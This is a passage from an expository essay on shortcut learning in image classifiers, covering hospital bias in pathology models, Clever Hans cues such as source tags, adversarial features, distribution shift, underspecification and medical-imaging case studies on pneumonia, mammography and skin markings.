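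Those figures show that the models encode which hospital a sample came from. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, tried to remove that information, using 4,029 small patches of tissue from two types of breast cancer treated at four hospitals. Zhang left each foundation model unchanged and trained an extra layer on top of it, along with two classifiers, one for cancer type and one for hospital. Training adjusted the layer to help the cancer classifier and hinder the hospital classifier. For UNI, a widely used model, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, close to chance, while the AUC for cancer type fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Across all eleven models, the cancer AUC never fell by more than 0.02.

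So a classifier can tell these cancers apart almost as well without most of the information about the hospital. This doesn't show that the original classifiers ignored the hospital, because Zhang retrained the cancer classifier from scratch on the altered representations, and it could have learned to use other cues. Zhang had also balanced the cancers across hospitals, so knowing the hospital was little help in predicting the diagnosis. The task was easy too, because Zhang kept only patches whose cancer type another model recognised with high confidence. Finally, although one hospital classifier reached an AUC of only 0.58, a better one might have found remaining information about the hospital.

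In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers learn to rely on the hospital by building training sets in which the link between hospital and diagnosis rose in five steps from none to the strongest possible. They held the number of slides constant and tested every classifier on slides with no such link, so a classifier that ignored the hospital should have lost little accuracy. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, substantially so for most combinations of model and dataset. Two models, both trained on images together with text, lost little accuracy on one breast-cancer dataset.

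Information about the hospital can thus be harmless in a model until someone trains a classifier on data in which it predicts the diagnosis. Removing it afterwards is difficult. Carretero and colleagues tried a standard statistical correction that subtracts each hospital's average shift from the representations. It lowered their overall measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations, possibly because it also removed some information about the disease. Retraining the foundation model may work better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the representations of every retrained model became less organised by hospital and still separated the classes almost as well. This result only describes what the representations encode, though, and a classifier might still rely on the hospital information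 that remains.

### The source tag and the blue border

The best-known demonstration of reliance uses ordinary photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small patterns in a photograph and applies a linear rule to the summary, and the other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The benchmark scores each class by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photographs containing the object above the rest. Averaged over all classes, the network scored 72% and the Fisher vector classifier 60%, but for horses they were nearly level, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

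Lapuschkin and colleagues then made relevance maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to an output. For the network, the maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they often highlighted the bottom left corner, where a small line of text named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, in both the training and test sets, and the tagged ones all came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

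A map only suggests that a cue matters, so the team tested the tag by altering the pictures. When they erased it from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified the photograph as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse. These edits work like Pfungst's tests of the horse Hans with blinders and a deliberate bow, because they change the suspected cue and leave the rest of the scene alone.

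The tag cannot explain the whole score, since four-fifths of the horse photographs had none. The team therefore sorted the classifier's relevance maps into groups of similar ones. The horse maps fell into four groups, centred on a horse and rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, and hurdles and other showjumping equipment. The 80.5% score for horses had averaged over several strategies, only one of which relied on the horse. The same classifier recognised boats by the water beneath them, and it labelled a picture of a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

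The network may have handled horses better partly because of its earlier training. ImageNet has many pictures of horses and zebras, and Lapuschkin and colleagues think these had already taught the network what such animals look like. But the network had a shortcut of its own for aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the developers had shrunk each photograph and filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels along its edge. For a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced smooth bands of blue. The developers noticed no problem when they looked through the maps by eye, but sorting the maps by similarity revealed a group of aeroplane photographs in which the top and bottom borders contributed heavily to the answer.

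Here too the team tested the cue by changing it, squaring the photographs in five other ways: mirroring the image at its edges, cropping it, or filling the strips with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. Each of these lowered the network's average score for "aeroplane" on photographs of aeroplanes, and noise lowered it most. On photographs of other things, plain strips raised the aeroplane score compared with cropping, mirroring or noise. The effect was greater when the strips lay at the top and bottom, as they would in a photograph of something in the sky. Even so, most of the network's evidence came from the aeroplane itself. A classifier can therefore rely mainly on the right cue and still rely partly on a wrong one. The developers had created this wrong cue when they prepared the data, and it was not in the original photographs.

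### Clever Hans without labels

Both of those classifiers learned their shortcuts from labelled examples. Unsupervised models learn without task labels, for instance by matching pictures to their captions, and many classifiers now depend on the representations these models produce. A shortcut in one such model can pass to every classifier built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found such shortcuts in models that learn what normal images look like and flag the exceptions. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to models that produce general-purpose representations.

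In a medical example, Kauffmann and colleagues simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when X-rays of infected patients were scarce. They combined a small public collection of COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays with a large older one from the US National Institutes of Health, all of it negative. They represented the X-rays with PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images to captions, and trained a classifier on the representations. The classifier averaged 88.6% accuracy over the two classes. It was right about every X-ray from the older collection, where recognising the source was enough to get the answer. On X-rays from the newer collection, it averaged 75.2% and wrongly classified 40% of the patients without COVID as positive. Relevance maps for pairs of COVID-positive X-rays suggested that PubMedCLIP represented them as similar because both had writing on them.

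The two collections differ in many ways, so the gap between them does not by itself show that the writing caused it. An experiment with photographs of trucks isolates the cue better. The maps suggested that CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP derives, matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP sorted eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. When the team put the logo on every picture, accuracy fell to 80.5%. With the logo still there, removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought accuracy back to 85.0%. The logo barely reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on two other unsupervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, or of an ordinary supervised network.

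SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. In photographs of fish, both responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. Their accuracy fell on a rebalanced set in which every photograph contained people, so that a person's presence no longer helped identify the species. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%, while a supervised network's fell only from 86.2% to 84.2%.

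Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning methods more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by recognising that two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the frame is an easy cue. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so text in the picture is a useful cue. If they are right, cleaning the data for one diagnostic task will not be enough, because the representation already emphasised text or people before anyone chose the task.

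Their last example is a detector of manufacturing defects, which scores a product by how far its photograph differs, pixel by pixel, from photographs of flawless ones. It missed only 4% of defects on the test set. Much of the score came from the defects, but part of it came from very fine variations in the background. The team then switched to a better program for shrinking the photographs, one that smooths the result. The share of missed defects rose to 26%, although the image quality had improved. Blurring the images before the detector compared them removed most of the problem.

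### Cues that no human uses

Source tags and logos are easy to judge, since anyone can see that a line of text does not make an animal a horse. It is harder to judge a cue that has predicted the class in every setting tested, but that no human would use or could even see.

Such cues came to light through adversarial examples, images that somebody has altered very slightly to make a classifier fail. In a famous one, a change too faint for people to notice turned a network's answer for a photograph of a panda into "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. Researchers first took these failures for a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the altered pixels carry real information. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, labelled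 y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E stands for the average over all images. A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ from a set of permitted small ones:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Standard training rewards a classifier only for accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier" than any other equally predictive feature.

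To test whether the invisible features are useful on their own, the researchers built a training set whose labels look meaningless to a human. For each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they picked a new class at random and altered the image imperceptibly until an existing network assigned it that class. They then used that class as the label, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

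A later analysis found that the alterations had, to a small extent, added visible features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the experiment that addresses this problem. They gave every class a fixed substitute label, so that all dogs were labelled "cat", for instance, and anything the network learned from the dogs' visible features would lead it to the wrong answer on the test. The network still got 43.7% of the test right. Those correct answers must have come from features that humans cannot see.

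In some sense, then, a network that uses such features is not making a mistake, because the features also hold in new photographs. Whether its reasons are sound is a further question, which Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Nearly everyone expects the next emeralds to be green, but it is hard to say what justifies this. The rules about the marker and the disease present the same difficulty on a small scale, because they agree on 88% of the first hospital's patients but diverge at the second.

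W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. As Buckner points out, this justifies trusting the human sense of similarity as a starting point, and Quine himself expected mature sciences to outgrow it. But Quine's argument is no reason to think that only the patterns people notice will hold in future. Buckner suggests that success at tasks such as predicting how proteins fold may depend on features humans cannot grasp. Geirhos and colleagues likewise allow that the aim in medicine may be to improve on human judgement, in which case copying the human strategy would defeat that aim.

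An unfamiliar strategy can therefore be sound, depending on where the pattern it relies on comes from. Buckner draws a comparison with lens flares, which can be useful for prediction although they are artefacts of the camera. A faint texture that a tumour produces in the surrounding tissue would be a proper basis for a diagnosis even if no pathologist had ever seen it, but an equally faint texture produced by the scanner would not be, however well it predicted the diagnosis. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds both kinds of pattern in neural networks: small patterns that look meaningless but are linked to recognisable features of the object, and patterns that are artefacts of the dataset and independent of those features. Researchers still dispute how many of the invisible features belong to the object, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disagrees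 with Ilyas and colleagues.

When a classifier relies on an unfamiliar pattern, people lose the usual way of foreseeing its failures. A doctor who knows that a classifier relies on a marker can predict that it will fail in a hospital that uses the marker differently. Nobody can make that prediction about a pattern they cannot see or name. Engineers running a defect detector like the one Kauffmann and colleagues tested could reasonably install better resizing software, with no reason to suspect that it would erase part of the evidence the detector was using.

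## Whether accuracy carries over to new conditions

Premise 3 of the argument from a test score to trust is that the conditions of use resemble those of the test. The two never match exactly. For example, hospitals replace their scanners and cities repaint their road markings. How much a difference matters depends on what changed and whether the classifier relied on it.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

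A distribution shift is a difference between the cases in the test and those in use. If x is an input and y its true class, the probability of meeting the two together can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The main kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, but not how they relate to the labels | A pedestrian detector tested in daylight goes into use at dusk |
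| Label shift | How common each class is, but not what its members look like | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | How inputs relate to labels | Doctors adopt a stricter definition of a disease, so some X-rays move from "ill" to "healthy" |

Label shift is the easiest to allow for, because sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The accuracy of the invented pneumonia classifier would fall only from 94.5% to 92.5% if half the patients were ill instead of a tenth. Concept shift can be much worse. In the earlier example of the machine that left a marker on its images, a patient with the marker but no sign of disease had an 84% chance of being ill at the first hospital. At the second, where the marker was unrelated to disease, a patient with the same image had a 10% chance.

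A classifier that relies on the wrong cue can perform worse when either the mix of inputs or the relation between cue and label changes. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives an example of each from classifying faces by gender. A model trained only on faces with black hair became less confident when all the test faces had grey hair. Another model was trained on data in which hair colour correlated with gender, and its answers reversed when that correlation was reversed.

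### The case for accuracy

A defender of test scores can point to a large body of evidence that better classifiers stay better when conditions change. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew new images from the original sources and repeated the original selection and labelling steps as closely as they could. Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But their order hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 the relation was close to a straight line:

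new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

Each extra percentage point on the old test therefore corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. This is evidence against the worry that years of repeated use had inflated scores on public test sets. If developers had merely been tuning their classifiers to the old images, later classifiers should have improved little on new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the classifiers scored almost as high as they had on the original ImageNet test.

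In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and much larger changes in the data. They used R² to measure how well a straight line predicts accuracy on the changed data from accuracy on the original data. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no linear relation.

| Original data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same ten classes from another source (CINIC-10) | 0.991 |
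| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from cameras in new places | 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.536 for others |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise | 0.44 |

For most of these shifts, neural networks and much older methods fell on the same line. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

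Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this might happen. Each class is a cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes them in a random direction. For a linear classifier, it follows that

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal bell curve. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier that was 95% accurate falls to about 87.5%, and one that was 99% accurate falls to about 94.8%. Both get worse, but the better one stays ahead.

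The derivation assumes that the random push is independent of the classifier. The relation can fail if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the push. Losing a shortcut is more like the adversary's choice than a random push, because it affects the cue that the classifier uses.

Even a perfect line supports only part of premise 3. It justifies choosing the more accurate of two classifiers, but not expecting its error rate to stay the same. Finding the line requires labelled cases from the new conditions, which could also be used to test the classifier directly. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) tries to avoid the need for labels by predicting accuracy under the new conditions from how often models agree with one another. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared methods of predicting performance under shift and found that most do well on artificial corruptions but generally fail on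 natural shifts.

### When the more accurate classifier does worse

Miller and colleagues also found an exception in medicine. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models must decide whether each image contains a tumour. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

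In the same collection, Teney, Oh and colleagues found that higher accuracy at the original hospitals could go with lower accuracy at the new one (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all ten, further training slightly raised accuracy at the original hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The trend was clearer when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features.

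Earlier studies could easily have missed the inverse trend, because it disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph. They found inverse relations of varying strength in four of five other datasets, including the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. A developer who stopped training at the highest ordinary test score would often have passed over a version that worked better on the shifted data.

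Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the usual positive correlation between test accuracy and accuracy under new conditions. This is a concern in medicine, where wrong labels are common.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When those conditions hold, models with higher accuracy on the original data no longer tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted data. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show this correlation, so they are poor tests for reliance on spurious features. A strong correlation may therefore mean only that those features still worked on the shifted data. In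 Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen calls such benchmarks inappropriate for settings that include medical diagnosis.

The second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shows that a positive correlation between original and shifted accuracy can also hide large subsets of cases where the correlation is negative. The team trained 1,800 models to tell chest X-rays with some abnormal finding from those with none. The training images came from four collections, and the shifted test images came from a fifth collection. Over all 71,433 shifted images, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86. The team then used a program to search for the images on which this correlation was lowest, and it was −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images,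 77% of the total. The strong overall correlation must therefore have come mostly from the other 23%.

A program that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the team checked for this. They used some models to choose the images and different models to measure the correlation. The reversal persisted even when the two groups of models had different kinds of architecture. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and on the images that models most often got wrong it was close to zero, so the search had not merely collected hard cases. The search also came up nearly empty on some data:

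| Task | Shifted test images | Largest subset found with a clearly negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Tumours in tissue, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Tumours in tissue, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Animals in wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

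In the wildlife photographs, the program left out images that resembled the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight. The images it selected included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. For the X-rays, the selected patients differed from the rest in sex, race and some clinical findings, but no simple description covers them all. A negative correlation shows only that the models' ranking tends to reverse, not that any model does badly. On the tissue images, every model stayed above chance on the selected subset.

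Worst-group accuracy, which can reveal failures hidden by an average, may not predict performance after a shift either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) changed how strongly the source of each example was linked to its label. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on the original data did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy after the change. Although five runs are few, the size of the change was a much better predictor. A developer cannot learn the size of the change from the original test.

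### Equal scores, different classifiers

Underspecification is the condition in which one training procedure can return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define it through the expected loss, R(f), which is the average penalty for a model f's errors on new cases from the training distribution. Let F be all the models that the procedure could return. The near-best ones form the set

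F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ lowest achievable R + ε }

for some small ε. The procedure is underspecified if F* contains many different models. That is harmless if they also behave alike in use. If they do not, the procedure may return any of them, because it selects only for low loss. A larger test set drawn from the same distribution would not help, since the models' true losses are nearly equal.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two versions fit the early counts equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and under 5% in the second.

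The same can happen with images. Suppose a test set has 2,000 images, half of them from ill patients, and a cue such as a scanner's marker correctly indicates whether the patient is ill in all but 10. A classifier that relies only on the cue gets 1,990 images right, an accuracy of 99.5%. A classifier that relies on signs of the disease and makes 10 mistakes gets the same score. At a hospital where the cue appears at random, the first classifier will be right half the time, while the second will still be 99.5% accurate if the disease looks the same there.

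If the training set has the same proportions, only one training image in 200 contradicts the cue. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls these "bias-conflicting" examples. A learner can use them to avoid depending on the cue, but they may not be enough. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses why linear classifiers can learn to use a spurious feature even in easy tasks where they should succeed without it.

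Underspecification differs from the case in which relying on the wrong cue raises the score. In the earlier marker example, the marker predicted the disease better than its visible signs did, so a classifier that ignored the marker would have scored lower. In the example with 2,000 images, the signs of disease are enough on their own, and using the cue does not raise the score. A developer could therefore choose the better classifier without accepting a lower score, but could not tell from the score which one it is.

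Retraining with different random seeds can help tell the two situations apart. If the data reward the wrong cue, every version should fail in much the same way. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) found this in a widely used collection of real and fake news, where a small language model learned to recognise signs of each article's source. The study measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fakes that are flagged. Across five seeds, F1 averaged 0.9999 on validation data and 0.26 on articles about new topics, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Part of the drop came from the threshold for calling an article fake. The AUC was still 0.95 on the new topics, and the best possible threshold would have raised F1 to 0.80, but choosing it would have required labelled articles on those topics.

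If the procedure is underspecified, the versions should instead fail to different degrees. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, with different random seeds. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. For changes in brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed mattered much more for some kinds of change than for others.

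These results are compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network that was 86.2% accurate on ordinary photographs and averaged 55.5% on pixelated ones, far above ResNet-50. Developers can therefore use original accuracy to tell a good design from a mediocre one, but not to pick the best of 50 copies whose scores are almost the same.

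Developers can also deliberately look for alternative models. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models at once and penalised them for responding to the same features. When answering questions about pictures, three of the models gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the picture. To choose among such models, developers need information that the original test does not contain, such as data from the new conditions or an expert's knowledge of which cues a model should use.

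### Ten retinal models and ten skin models

D'Amour and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on two medical systems designed for real use. The first detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions on the same images from the United States and India, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They compared the versions on the standard test set of 3,712 images and on 287 images from a type of camera not used in training.

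The ten AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Smaller samples produce more variation by themselves, so the team tested whether the difference in sample size could explain this. It probably could not, because the difference in spread was 2.47 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 0.7% of the time. Two of the versions also had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match the actual share of patients with the disease) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The experiment covers one new camera and ten versions, so it shows that the seed can matter but gives only a rough idea of how much.

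The evidence from the second system, which identifies skin conditions from photographs, is weaker. The team again trained ten versions with different random starting values, then compared their accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). They repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and remeasured the spread in accuracy to see how much to expect from chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced at least as much spread as the real groups.

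| Skin type | Images | p-value | Variation between the ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 | Within sampling noise |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 | Within sampling noise |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 | Probably more than sampling noise |
| V | 109 | 0.42 | Within sampling noise |

Only the type IV result suggests a real difference between versions, and the evidence is not strong. If the seed made no difference in any of the four groups and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still be 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory. The type V test used only 109 images, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

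They recommend checking required behaviour directly with stress tests, which can compare performance across subgroups, use shifted data or alter single inputs. The results also imply that a stress test covers only the trained model it was run on. If developers retrain a retinal classifier that a clinic has tested on its own camera, even on the same data with the same code, the new version may have the same overall score but perform differently on that camera. The clinic therefore needs to test it again.

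## Evidence from medical diagnosis

A medical image is shaped by the hospital, machine and staff that produced it, as well as by the patient's body. Hospitals tend to examine their sickest patients in particular wards and on particular machines, so signs of where and how an image was made often correlate with illness. Diagnostic classifiers are therefore a hard test for two premises of the argument from a test score to trust, premise 3 (that the conditions of use resemble the test) and premise 4 (that a high-scoring classifier must be using sound cues). Some of the studies also undermine premise 2, because a classifier can raise the scores they examine by making distinctions that no doctor needs to make.

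### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks that read X-rays work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. They believed this was the first such test. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the same neural network design on NIH X-rays, on Mount Sinai X-rays and on both together.

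| Training films | AUC on new films from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

In three of the five outside comparisons, the AUC was significantly lower than on new films from the training hospitals. In the other two, networks that were each trained at a single source were tested on Indiana films, and their AUCs did not differ significantly from those on new films from their own source. This is only weak evidence that they transfer well, because 39 of the 3,807 Indiana films showed pneumonia. The Mount Sinai network's AUC of 0.756 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.674 to 0.838, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

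The score of 0.931 is odd, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. The explanation is that AUC counts correctly ranked pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, and in a pooled test set many pairs contain one patient from each hospital. About 34% of Mount Sinai's films had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH's. If the test set had the same rates, the pairs divided roughly as follows:

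| Film with pneumonia | Film without | Share of pairs | Share ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | Nearly all, to produce a pooled AUC of 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | 0.733 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | Unknown |

A program that ignored the lungs and scored every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film would correctly rank 73% of the pairs of diseased and healthy films. It would tie on the 25% in which both films came from the same hospital. Ties count as half, so its AUC would be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this on the real test set and got an AUC of 0.861.

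Premise 2 is therefore false for the pooled score. A doctor at Mount Sinai has to find pneumonia among Mount Sinai's patients, and most of the pairs used to compute the 0.931 are irrelevant to that task. With the alarm threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, the network correctly cleared 71% of the healthy films in the pooled set, but only 45% of those at Mount Sinai and 23% of those at the NIH.

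The same arithmetic explains much of the drop to 0.815 in Indiana, where telling two hospitals apart no longer raised the network's score. The network may have performed about as well on Indiana's films as on Mount Sinai's, since 0.815 is close to its score within Mount Sinai. It is also higher than either single-source network scored in Indiana, although with 39 cases the differences could be due to chance.

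The network could have used the hospital as a cue, since a second network trained to name the source was right about 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

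Zech and colleagues tested for reliance by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
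| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. Each Indiana figure is imprecise, but the pattern holds for imbalances in either direction. This counts against premise 4, since a network that relied only on signs of pneumonia should have gained little from the imbalance.

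Even within one hospital, a classifier could predict pneumonia partly from which department took the film. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency films without error in 6,254 cases, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41% against 33%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital had stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

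### Mammograms from two countries

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, found the same inflation in breast-cancer screening and reduced it. Their test set combined 11,593 American examinations, 0.9% of them with cancer, and 1,880 British ones, 31.4% of them with cancer because that collection included extra cancer cases. They then retrained the classifier on data in which the two countries contributed equal numbers of examinations with cancer and equal numbers without, so that the country no longer helped predict cancer.

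| Training | AUC, US | AUC, UK | AUC, both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Balanced by country | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |

The retrained classifier scored higher than the earlier version in each country but lower on the two countries' combined data. A developer who relied on the combined score would have kept the earlier version, which did worse for women in both countries.

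A similar problem arose within the American data. Some examinations were diagnostic, meaning that doctors ordered them to investigate a possible problem, and these were about ten times as likely to show cancer as routine screening. The balanced classifier had an AUC of 0.861 on American screening examinations and 0.862 on diagnostic ones, but 0.903 on the two together. Tsue and colleagues then removed all diagnostic examinations from training, and with them three-quarters of the American training cancers. The AUC on American screening examinations still rose to 0.882. That test included only 102 cancers, so the rise could be chance, but removing so many examples did not visibly worsen the classifier's performance.

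They also trained a network on images from which they had deleted the breast, leaving only the small printed markers that give the side and angle of view. It still predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.691 in the American data, where images without markers were about twice as likely to come from women with cancer. In the British data the AUC was 0.542, close to chance. The experiment shows that the markers carried information about the diagnosis, but not that the full classifier relied on them, because the team had erased everything outside the breast before training it.

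*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined a melanoma-detecting network that was already on the market in Europe as an approved medical device. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, and the study compared the network's performance on magnified photographs with and without these markings. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and so produced more false alarms on harmless moles, as Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) reports. This failure concerns premise 3 directly, and a clinic can prevent it by photographing moles before marking them.

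### A shortcut that survives an outside test

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) points out that these teams had usually taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negatives from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, even a medically irrelevant one, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

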